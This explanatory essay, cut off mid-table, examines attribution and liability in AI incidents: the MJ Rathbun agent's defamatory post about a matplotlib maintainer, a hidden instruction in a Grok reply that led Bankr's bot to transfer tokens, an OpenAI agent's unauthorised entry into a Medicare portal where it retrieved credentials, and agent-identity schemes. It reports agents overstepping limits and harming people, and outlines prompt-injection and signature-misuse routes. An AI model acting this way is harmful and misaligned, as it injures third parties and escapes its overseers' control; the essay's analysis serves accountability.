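In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, under the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the project, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he closed the proposal. The project required any new code to involve a person who understood it, and it had reserved this task for beginners.

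The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, using his record of contributions, personal details from the web and some invented facts. A later post apologised, and the account went on offering code to other projects.

Several signs pointed to an agent. Willison (2026) noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the profile, which is typical of OpenClaw accounts, and judged the code clearly AI-generated. The name did not help identify the operator. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile photo to Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943.

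Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. Shambaugh counts a 59-hour stretch, with the attack about eight hours in, and considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

The agent's unbroken public activity is good evidence that software was running, because one person would have had to sleep. But an operator could have sent the agent one sentence at any point in the first eight hours without leaving a gap in that activity. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was a response to other people, so he thought the results reflected the habits of users in the United States more than the agent's own.

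### The operator's account

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment". Shambaugh published the main parts of the statement. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, blog about the work and set its own reminders to check GitHub. The operator claimed to have sent mostly short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running for six more days.

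One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator very likely left out the word "not", because the rest of the statement makes sense only with it. Just before that line, the operator wrote "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile". Anyone quoting the line should still print it as written and explain the likely error.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the OpenClaw file that describes an agent's persona. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. It did not mention Shambaugh or retaliation, and he found no sign of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

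The file's edit history would be more useful than its final text, because dated changes could show which lines were there when the attack was written, and perhaps whether the agent had added them. OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to update the file, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about backing down and free speech had appeared. The misspelled parts seem to be a person's writing, and others seem to be a model's. Shambaugh had asked for the history before the operator came forward.

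The agent published nearly the same file on its blog, without the last few lines. This match is weak evidence, because the operator could also post to the blog. The agent's other remarks about itself are also weak evidence. It wrote in a comment that it had received guidance only after the attack, which agrees with the operator's account, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh found the comment too confused to rely on.

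Outsiders could not verify who the operator was, whether the SOUL.md was genuine or what messages the agent had received. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to prove they had access to it, but that would have shown only who had access that day. The operator had rotated between models from several companies so that no company had a complete record of the agent's activity, so an investigator would need logs from all of them.

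### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh set out three ways the attack could have come about and gave his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Evidence he gives for it | His odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | The 59-hour run; research and long posts produced too fast for a person; writing typical of a model; a combative SOUL.md; an apology and no further attacks; the operator's denial | 75% |
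| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | An anonymous and unverifiable operator; the ability to message the agent throughout; six days of silence; possible motives of attention or money | 20% |
| A person pretended to be an agent, or got the text from a chatbot by hand | No earlier attack of this kind; Li's study of Moltbook | 5% |

He divides the first explanation in two, depending on whether the operator wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md or the agent added them over time. He thinks the operator supplied some lines and the agent changed others.

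The evidence against the third explanation is strong, and the study Shambaugh cites in its favour doesn't support it. He reads Li as finding that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots. Li found irregular timing in 54.8% of the accounts with enough posts to classify. That figure doesn't measure the share of activity or show that humans were posing as bots.

It is much harder to tell whether the agent decided to write the attack itself or the operator asked for it, because most of the evidence for the first explanation fits the second equally well. If the operator had typed "write something harsh about this guy", the agent would still have done the research at machine speed, written in a model's style and worked through the night. Shambaugh also noticed that the agent's posts used straight apostrophes while the operator's statement used curly ones, as a word processor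 would. That helps to show that the operator didn't write the attack by hand, but the operator could still have asked for it.

There is little evidence to show whether a person or the model acted. The operator's denial doesn't help much, because a guilty operator would deny it too. The apology and the lack of further attacks suggest that nobody was trolling, though a troll might have stopped once the story became famous. A cryptocurrency called RATHBUN appeared an hour or two after the story took off, which could point to a profit motive. Shambaugh thinks opportunists probably launched it, which is plausible because strangers also launched tokens in Peter Steinberger's name.

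Others were less convinced that the agent acted alone. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reposted Shambaugh's summary, which called the attack autonomous, and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know this without seeing the prompt. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected that an operator was role-playing through the agent. Feenberg's objection is sound, but the commenter's is weaker because the agent's first matplotlib proposal had just been rejected, and a model's tone can change with its recent input.

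Shambaugh's odds still imply that an AI model almost certainly wrote the post. A model wrote it under the first two explanations, which together make up 95%, and possibly under the third. But it is unknown whether the operator asked for it, so describing the post as written by AI is more accurate than calling the attack autonomous.

### How new evidence should change the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update such odds. Multiply the probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then divide each result by the sum of all the results:

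new probability = (old probability × chance of the evidence) / sum of these products for all explanations

All the chances used below are assumptions made up for illustration.

Shambaugh's odds already take the 59-hour run into account, so applying it to them would count it twice. A simple example can instead start with a probability of one third for each explanation: the agent acted alone, the operator directed it, or a person was pretending. If such a run has a chance of 0.8 under each of the first two explanations and 0.05 under the third, the new probabilities are about 48.5%, 48.5% and 3%. The run almost rules out the third explanation but doesn't help to choose between the first two, because it is equally likely under both.

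Suppose someone obtains a log of everything the agent received before the attack, and it contains no request to attack Shambaugh. This would be new evidence, so his odds can serve as the starting point. The log's value as evidence depends heavily on who supplies it.

| Explanation | Starting odds | Assumed chance of this log from the model providers | New odds | Assumed chance of this log from the operator | New odds |
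|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acted without direction | 75% | 0.9 | 93.1% | 0.9 | 79.4% |
| Operator directed or approved it | 20% | 0.2 | 5.5% | 0.7 | 16.5% |
| Person pretended to be an agent | 5% | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.7 | 4.1% |

With the providers' log, the first row comes to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and the other rows to 0.04 and 0.01, so the probability of the first explanation is 0.675 / 0.725, or 93.1%. An operator who had ordered the attack could delete the order before handing over a log, so a clean log from the operator is not very surprising even if the operator is guilty. The same file therefore raises the probability of the first explanation by 18 points if it comes from the providers and by about 4 if it comes from the operator.

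An investigator can combine several pieces of evidence by repeating the calculation for each, but only if each adds something the others don't. If a model wrote the posts, that would explain the speed of the research, the writing style and the length of the posts. Treating these as three independent clues would count one fact three times and make the investigator far too confident.

Reasonable people could disagree with the 0.7, and different assumptions would give different results. Writing the numbers down shows where people disagree. For example, two investigators might both accept Shambaugh's 75% but give very different weight to the operator's statement, because one thinks a guilty operator would probably have stayed silent and the other thinks a guilty operator would have said the same thing.

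### The harm, and the clues left unpublished

Shambaugh could handle the insults, but worried about who would read them later. He imagined an employer asking a chatbot to review his job application, and the chatbot finding the post and reporting that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He spent hours that day writing his own account so anyone searching his name would find it too. Ars Technica then published an article attributing quotes to him that he had never said, and later withdrew it.

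Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He saw only some of the comments, and some may have come from other bots, but his estimate suggests that readers who saw the agent's version first often believed it. They could not have known from the post that the maintainers had reserved the task for beginners or had later decided the proposed speed-up was too fragile to use.

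Shambaugh has argued that it makes little difference whether a person or an agent started the attack, since either way such attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace. This is a fair warning to the public, and the damage to him was the same in either case. But ordering an attack and supervising an agent badly are different faults with different remedies, since better supervision would do little about an operator who wanted the attack.

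Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. Withholding the clues was good for accuracy as well as for the operator's safety. Such clues can fit thousands of people, and a crowd that picked the wrong person would have harmed a stranger as the agent had harmed Shambaugh.

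## Recording the incident and deciding who is responsible

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, have entries on the loss from the wallet that Bankr created for @grok. Readers will consult them long after the original posts have gone, and some will count entries to compare companies. The AI Incident Database entry names a human editor. For the OECD monitor, software gathers news stories and an AI model writes the summary.

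### Two entries for one loss

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Bankr, xAI and four general groups, such as chatbot developers | No company |
| Deployer | Bankr, cryptocurrency service providers and the X user who sent the prompt | No company |
| Harmed party | Holders of DRB and three broader groups of cryptocurrency owners | "Consumers" |
| Value of the loss | About $200,000, though one of the two attached press reports gives $150,000 | $150,000–$200,000 in one paragraph, about $155,000–$180,000 in the next |

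The AI Incident Database puts the single word "Alleged" before its whole list of developers, deployers and harmed parties. The word covers undisputed facts, such as that xAI developed Grok and that Bankr ran its own bot, as well as the much more serious allegation that a particular X account belonged to the person who took the tokens. The qualifiers in the description are also oddly placed. The transfer "reportedly" took place on Base, although anyone can look it up there, but the statement that funds were later "returned or converted" has no qualifier, even though reports conflict on how much came back.

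Listing the X user as a deployer is odd too. A deployer normally puts a system into service, but this user only wrote to one already running. The entry has no separate place for an attacker, so the editor may have had to choose the nearest role. The entry also omits Privy, whose service held the keys.

The OECD entry names Grok and Bankrbot but not the companies behind them. Its model-written summary repeats the press's description of the wallet as "verified" and attributes the incident to a "malfunction" of the AI system. "Malfunction" is a doubtful description of Bankr's part in the incident, because the bot treated a post from @grok as a customer's order, as its programmers had designed it to do. The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views, so writing "according to the OECD, the wallet was verified" would wrongly attribute a news site's description to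 the OECD.

Both entries omit the fact that matters most for responsibility, which is that Bankr had dropped its earlier block on Grok.

### How a wrong name changes the counts

A researcher ranking AI companies by number of incidents would get different counts for this loss from the two databases. In the first, xAI has one incident and Bankr has one, or two if the researcher adds the developer and deployer lists together. In the second, neither company has any. A chart of deployers would also show the alleged thief beside Bankr.

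Recording an incident under the wrong company distorts comparisons more than leaving the company's name out. Suppose a company called North has 12 incidents and another called South has 8. If editors mistakenly file three of North's incidents under South, the totals become 9 and 11, and South looks worse. Each mistake changes the difference between the totals by two, because it takes one incident from North and adds one to South, whereas a missing name changes the difference by one.

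Such mistakes are likely to favour some companies. Journalists tend to put the best-known name in the headline, and "Grok's wallet" is a better headline than "a wallet that Bankr opened automatically". If a company's model runs inside thousands of other firms' products, the company will be listed in incidents involving any of them if editors list the model's developer, and in almost none if they list only the deployer. Either policy is defensible, but researchers can't interpret a count unless they know which one the editors followed. Even correct counts favour small companies, because a product with more users has more chances to go wrong.

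A wrong name can also harm people. Traders, for example, pestered Peter Steinberger about tokens he had nothing to do with.

### The Medicare portal breach

Databases can record only incidents that someone has noticed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where the agency Services Australia publishes health spending totals. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and took steps that OpenAI had not authorised.

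OpenAI built the model, ran it and gave it the task. No contractor or outside customer could share the blame, so responsibility is far easier to assign than in the Grok wallet case. Even so, the Australian government did not know about the incident for nearly twelve weeks.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent gained access at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office was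 told nine days after the email arrived.

The timeline contains no alert, complaint or investigation at Services Australia between the breach and OpenAI's email. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's message. The portal's server may well have logged the visit, but the public evidence suggests that nobody recognised it as a breach before September.

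Even a complete log might not have identified the visitor. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined copies of the portal's code saved by the Internet Archive. An upgrade in March 2025 had added a login page but also allowed guest access, and the code sent anyone asking for Medicare statistics to a web address that needed no password. The log would probably show such requests as a guest's, with a network address. Unless that network address was recognisably OpenAI's, the agency would have had no obvious party to ask. Martin reported in late September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

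### What the agent did there

The archived code led some researchers to question whether the agent had hacked anything. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this was still unclear. The article also offers an innocent explanation for the files the agent was said to have written to the server. The portal had created an image file for every chart request since at least 2018.

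Guest access explains how the agent could reach the portal without a password, but not the rest of OpenAI's account. In an email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and that it had created "a small test file" and read it back. The email describes a test file rather than a chart, so the evidence for unauthorised access is stronger than the archived code suggests. However, most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny notes that nobody has verified the technique.

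OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, it reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology for access that it had not authorised. According to Bot Mutiny, this post said that the model had retrieved credentials. iTnews put the change in its headline, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. OpenAI was still reviewing its data, so its first statement may have been honest. But anyone who copied that statement into a database on 11 September and never updated the entry would have left a false statement there under OpenAI's name.

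Dates also need care. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, a month late. That error would shorten the delay before OpenAI's email from about 12 weeks to about 8. Reports that give 18 June and 19 June are both right, because the breach began on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days to the email by starting from the American date and ending on the Australian one. In UTC, the breach began at about 18:00 on 18 June and the email arrived at 16:42 on 9 September, just under 83 days later.

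Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned to share partial information sooner. The same lesson applies to anyone keeping a record, because an early entry that states what is uncertain gives the victim a chance to save its logs. If the entry is held back for three months until it is complete, the logs may already be gone.

The government's response could fill part of this gap. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation only to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting, which is weaker than its headline. The recommendations, from the prime minister's department (PM&C) in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, also include options for an offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Section 478.1 of Australia's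 Criminal Code, an existing federal offence, requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Proving that against OpenAI would be difficult if no employee knew what the agent was doing, so the new offence would matter a good deal.

### Ars Technica's retraction

The news site Ars Technica had to correct its coverage of MJ Rathbun after publishing quotes that Scott Shambaugh never said. According to Shambaugh, the site admitted that AI had generated the quotes, and its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

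Ars Technica took the article down with a note that the story did not meet its standards. Some readers concluded that the agent's attack on Shambaugh was the part that was untrue, so he asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction. His request was sensible, because when a page disappears, readers can't tell which of its claims were wrong, and other articles may go on repeating the false ones. A better correction leaves the page up, marks the false quotes, explains where they came from and gives the date of the change.

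Accurate reports can also go out of date. The same post by Shambaugh says that nobody had claimed the agent, but a line at the top now points to his later post about the operator coming forward. The copy saved as AI Incident Database's *Report 6893* (2026) includes that line. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* also says that nobody had claimed the agent, but it doesn't point to any later report. An investigator who relied on that article alone today would write that the operator had never come forward.

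Ars Technica was easy to hold to account because it had a name, a reputation to protect and a reporter who admitted the mistake. The agent's operator, by contrast, has remained anonymous.

### A model entry for the Grok wallet

The following entry puts each question on its own line, so that one line can be corrected without changing the others. Confidence is "high" if a reader can check the claim in a public record or if the parties with opposing interests agree on it. It is "low" if reports conflict or if the only source is one interested party.

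| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | On 4 May 2026, 3 billion DRB left the wallet that Bankr had created for the X account @grok. The transfer is in block 45543997 on Base. |
| Label | Press reports call it "Grok's wallet" and sometimes "verified". They give no source for the verification. |
| Control | Bankr's software turned posts into transfers, and Bankr could block them. xAI controlled @grok and could filter its replies. Privy managed the keys and says it could not sign on its own initiative. |
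| Authorship | An unidentified person wrote the hidden instruction. The Grok model wrote the reply that repeated it. Bankr's bot carried it out. No report shows a person at xAI or Bankr approving the payment. |
| Responsibility | No court decision reported. The attacker took the tokens. Bankr has disclosed that it dropped an earlier block on Grok. |
| Confidence | High for the amount, time and receiving address. High that the model wrote the reply. Medium for control, because Privy's description of Bankr's set-up is from March 2025. Low for the source of the membership token and the share of the funds returned. |
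| Last change | Date, editor, what changed and the evidence for it. |

The attacker's X handle is deliberately omitted. The AI Incident Database lists one, but it could have changed owners. The account number would be safer to use, and an editor could add it once platform records or token transfers link the account to the receiving address.

The entry also has no line for "the AI responsible". A court can't order a chatbot to repay anyone, and several people and companies could have prevented the loss. Which of them has to pay depends on the law, which has different rules for agreements and injuries.

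### Rules for contracts

Contract law determines whether an agent's action binds the person using it. Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999 that 49 US states have enacted, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. In their official comment, the drafters say that a person's acts include those of the person's "electronic agent", which they regard as the person's tool. The record's legal effect on that person depends on the context and any agreement between the parties.

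Section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. It also covers contracts between an electronic agent and an individual. A company therefore can't escape an online sale merely because no employee looked at it. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to fit them into the definition of an electronic agent.

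The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing the actions of an automated system. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. Under another article, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user could not have expected it. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but this one is a good guide to how governments are thinking.

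None of these rules makes anyone liable for an injury to a stranger. A defamed maintainer or a hacked agency usually has no contract with the agent's user, so attributing the action to the user does not by itself mean the user must pay damages.

### Rules for harm

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff sues someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The act removes only this defence and creates no new liability, so the plaintiff has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

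*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a company might try that defence. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt bought tickets relying on the airline's chatbot, which said that customers could buy tickets first and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

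Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which concerns harm rather than breach of contract, although the parties also had a contract. This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit the invented lamp shop well. The new owner could not plausibly tell the falsely accused customer that the support bot was a separate party, and the customer would not first have to find out whether the contractor or the AI company had made the mistake.

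### Applying the rules to the Grok wallet

The contract rules give Bankr little help against xAI. Bankr could argue that Grok was xAI's electronic agent and that Grok's reply was xAI's order to pay. But the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and Bankr had opened the wallet automatically without xAI asking for it. Even if a court attributed the post to xAI, the context would count against treating it as a payment order, because Bankr had seen a stranger trick Grok the year before.

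Article 7 of the UNCITRAL text leads to much the same result. Bankr used its bot to make payments, while xAI used Grok to answer questions from the public, so Bankr better fits "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The rule on unexpected actions would count against the attacker, who had hidden the instruction and must have known that nobody at xAI expected a payment. These rules apply only by analogy, since no report describes a contract among xAI, Bankr and the attacker.

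A claim for harm would start with the attacker, who deliberately obtained somebody else's tokens. If a California court heard a claim against Bankr or xAI, AB 316 would prevent either company from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Each could still blame the other, but Bankr would have the weaker defense because the earlier loss made a second one foreseeable. xAI could say it never asked for a wallet, though someone there very likely knew the wallet existed, given the publicity in 2025.

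It is less obvious who could sue. The AI Incident Database lists DRB holders as harmed, and some lost money when the price crashed. However, the stolen tokens were not theirs, and under US negligence law, courts often deny compensation for indirect, purely financial losses. xAI might have a claim to the tokens, but it hasn't behaved like an owner. A database can reasonably list a group as harmed without implying that any member has a legal claim, but a careful entry would make that distinction clear.

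### Applying them to MJ Rathbun's operator

Shambaugh had no contract with the operator, so the contract rules are of little use to him. GitHub's terms of service make the person who sets up a machine account responsible for its actions, but the operator made that promise only to GitHub. Shambaugh could still cite the terms as evidence that the operator had accepted this responsibility.

His most natural claim would be defamation. In the United States, he would generally have to show that the post contained false statements of fact that damaged his reputation, and that the operator was at least negligent. The invented facts are a better basis for a claim than the description of him as insecure, which is probably opinion.

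If the operator ordered the attack, fault would be easy to establish. If the agent acted alone, AB 316 would stop the operator from using the agent's autonomy as a defence in a case under California law, but Shambaugh would still have to prove carelessness. He could point to the instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, the permission to publish without review, and the message telling the agent to respond without asking. The operator could answer that nothing in the file mentioned attacking people and that such an attack was unheard of. That answer was fairly strong in February 2026, but it will be much weaker for the next operator, who can read about this case.

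We can judge the operator's conduct after the post was published without knowing who wrote it. The operator knew about the complaints and left the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh reproduces a comment from the agent's account arguing that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because the operator could have shut the agent down, withdrawn its GitHub credentials or deleted the post.

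A court could therefore find the operator responsible without deciding whether the operator ordered the attack, the question that divided Shambaugh's readers. The answer would still affect how serious the fault was, and perhaps the damages.

### The case for starting with the operator

Shambaugh wants laws that make operators liable, make agents traceable and require platforms to enforce these rules. There are good reasons to presume that the operator is responsible. The operator decides to start the agent, writes its instructions, gives it credentials and can switch it off. An injured person often knows nothing about the software, so a presumption spares them from working out which of several companies failed. It also gives operators a reason to read what their agents publish.

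One objection is that developers and platforms share control. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such an attack, whereas the OpenClaw agent had no such guardrails. The comparison is weak because, by the operator's account, the agent ran on models from several companies. If one of those models wrote the attack, its developer had a chance to prevent it. A developer can also fix a fault for thousands of operators at once, and an amateur running an agent at home may be unable to pay for the damage.

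A rule that blames "the operator" also doesn't settle who is responsible in the Grok wallet case, because xAI operated Grok and Bankr operated the bot that paid. For a business such as the lamp shop, it may also be fairer to start with the principal, as the tribunal did with Air Canada, because customers know the shop and have never heard of its contractor.

These objections justify letting an operator shift or share the blame, but they are weaker reasons for making the injured person first work out each party's role. A workable rule would presume that the operator, or the business the agent acts for, is responsible, and let that party recover money from a developer or platform that controlled the particular failure. To recover from xAI, Bankr would have to show that xAI should have filtered the reply. In the Medicare case, the rule would presume that OpenAI is responsible.

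Platforms are harder to sue because a US law, Section 230, generally protects a service such as GitHub from liability for what its users publish. It is less clear whether the law protects a company whose own model wrote the words.

### Suing someone without a name

A presumption against the operator helps little if nobody can identify the operator. US courts allow a plaintiff to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then request subpoenas, which are orders to hand over records. Shambaugh could subpoena GitHub for the account's email address and the IP addresses used to log in, then subpoena the email or internet provider for the customer's name. Each answer may lead only to another company, possibly one abroad.

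Courts also protect anonymous speech. Many follow *Dendrite International v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision, which requires the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous speaker and to produce evidence for the claim before a court reveals the speaker's name. This is a sensible way to protect human critics from being exposed by the companies they criticize. The rule is awkward to apply when the plaintiff can't yet show whether a person wrote the post, although evidence that the post was false and that somebody ran the account may be enough.

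A plaintiff in California also has only one year to file a defamation claim, and providers may delete their logs much sooner. If the agent's model runs on the operator's own computer, there is no model provider to subpoena. The Decoder reports Shambaugh's warning that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people, each of whom would have to start this process separately.

The cost alone would stop most of them. Moffatt recovered about C$800 from an airline whose name was on the website. A lawyer could easily charge more than that for the first subpoena.

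## Verifying which agent is acting

If an agent proved its identity when it acted, a person harmed by the action would need fewer subpoenas to find out whose agent it was. This proof should let other parties check whom they are dealing with, let investigators connect an action to the right agent afterwards, and let somebody step in when the agent malfunctions. Recent guidance on agents calls this aim traceable identity. An explorer tag or a co-author line can't reliably provide this, because people can add one without the named party's involvement.

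Chan and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal, in *IDs for AI Systems*, to give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, with information attached for anyone who deals with it. They compared this to aircraft, where an ID can pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. They thought IDs were most justified where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

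*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) developed the idea by treating an agent's ID as a container for other information. This information could come from identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to an existing legal identity, and from certification, which gives assurance about how the agent behaves. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype of a similar ID for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record lists the base model, its version and a linked human operator. Web Bot Auth and Agent Name Service, two designs for agents on the open internet, are more limited. They use domain names to identify a service or a named agent, and neither gives every chat session a number.

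### Signing web requests

A program that requests a web page normally identifies itself in a line of text called the user-agent string. Anyone can copy another program's string, so a bot can pass itself off as a search engine's crawler or an ordinary browser. Websites also keep lists of the network addresses that known bots use. But cloud companies share addresses between customers and reassign them, and in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) considers such a list out of date a week after it is written.

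Web Bot Auth adds a signature to the request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the steps:

1. The operator creates a key pair, keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the domain of the site it is contacting and the location of the published keys, together with the time of signing and an expiry time.
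3. The request carries the signature, a list of the parts it covers and the location of the keys.
4. The receiving site fetches the keys from that location, unless it has a recent copy, and checks the signature. A company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can do this for the site.
5. If the signature is valid, the site can log the location as the agent's identifier and use it to allow, slow down or block later requests.

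In this design operators vouch for themselves, since whoever controls the web location declares which keys belong to it. The site learns that somebody with one of those keys signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it learns "nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster could register a domain that looks like the lamp shop's, publish a key there and send valid signatures.

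A signature's value for attribution depends largely on what it covers. A signature that covers only the domain leaves out the page address, the type of request and any text the agent sent. Someone who obtained a copy, perhaps from a badly protected log, could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. The draft recommends expiry within 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether someone has already used a signature. If the lamp shop's bot had signed only the domain when it posted on Saturday, the signature would be good evidence that the bot had contacted the platform that evening, but much weaker evidence that it had sent the accusation. To connect the bot with the accusation, its software would also have to sign a digest of the message, which the draft allows but doesn't require.

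A careless check can also attribute a request to the wrong party. Suppose a site stores every key it has seen without recording where each one came from. An attacker whose key is already stored could sign a request and give OpenAI's location as the source. The site would find a matching key, accept the signature and log the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI couldn't detect this, because the site would never contact its server. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the key and its location together.

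A site that may need the evidence later has to save the signature, the parts of the request it covers and the public key, since operators remove old keys from their lists. If the OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal had signed its requests, and the server had saved the signatures, Services Australia would have had OpenAI's name on file from the first day, though it would still have had to notice the breach before it knew to look.

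Companies began using Web Bot Auth long before it was close to becoming a standard. According to Rijo, Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and first used the signatures to verify bots in July 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, adopted the draft only on 1 September 2026. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare all sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same method. Google calls its version experimental and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default. It signs only some requests, so an unsigned request labelled as coming from Google's agent may be genuine.

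The available traffic figures don't measure adoption of request signing, because they count all automated traffic, most of which could be unsigned. Rijo puts the share of web requests that come from machines at 57.4%. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026) also reports a share of more than half for the sites Cloudflare serves, and identifies AI agents as the fastest-growing part.

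### Names in a public log

Agent Name Service (ANS) is meant for agents that need to check each other before they exchange information or money. Its website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent whose name combines the domain payments.example.com with the version number 1.0.0.

An operator registers an agent's name with a registration authority, and a certificate connects the name to the agent's public key. The registration also goes into a transparency log, a public list designed so that others can detect whether anyone has altered or deleted an entry. A receipt from the log lets other people's software confirm that the entry exists. When another agent makes contact, it checks that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the agent it contacted has the private key.

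With ANS, the checker relies on both the domain's owner and an outside authority, and learns that the other agent holds the key registered for that name. The checker's own software determines what the agent is allowed to do.

The log should be especially useful after an incident because its dated entries can show which key was registered under a name on the day of an action, even if the domain has since changed hands. A Web Bot Auth key list shows only the keys in use now. The domain's owner can also watch the log for registrations they didn't make. Similar public logs of website certificates already help hold the companies that issue certificates to account. An ERC-8004 entry has a public history too, but its owner can list a domain without proving control of it.

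The ANS specifications were still drafts in late 2026. The project belongs to the Linux Foundation and offers a working implementation and software for Go, Rust and Java programmers. These make ANS easy to try, but they aren't evidence that many agents use it.

*Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) describes DNSid, a competitor to ANS that would give each agent a lasting identity based on an existing domain name. Its designers have submitted it to the IETF, and Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocol, has joined their advisory council. The designers are part of a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and would presumably profit if every agent needed a domain. That interest is a reason to ask whether agents need domains at all, though it isn't an argument against the design.

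### What the identifier refers to

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion at an IETF meeting about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. She says people in the field haven't always been precise about this. The difference matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a task, because a website may need to know about one of them, both or neither.

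| The identifier refers to | What a successful check shows | What can change while the identifier stays the same |
|---|---|---|
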